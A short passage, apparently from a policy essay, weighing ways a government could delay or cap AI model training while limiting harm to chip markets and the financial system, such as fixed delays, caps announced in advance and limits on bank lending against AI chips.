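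A government worried about markets could accept a short, fixed delay much more easily than a cap, because chip orders would recover within a couple of years. It could also announce a cap several years in advance so that builders could adjust before spending the money, although developers might then rush to train models before the deadline. And it could limit how much banks lend against AI chips before deciding on any limit for models, so that a strict limit would be less dangerous to the financial system.
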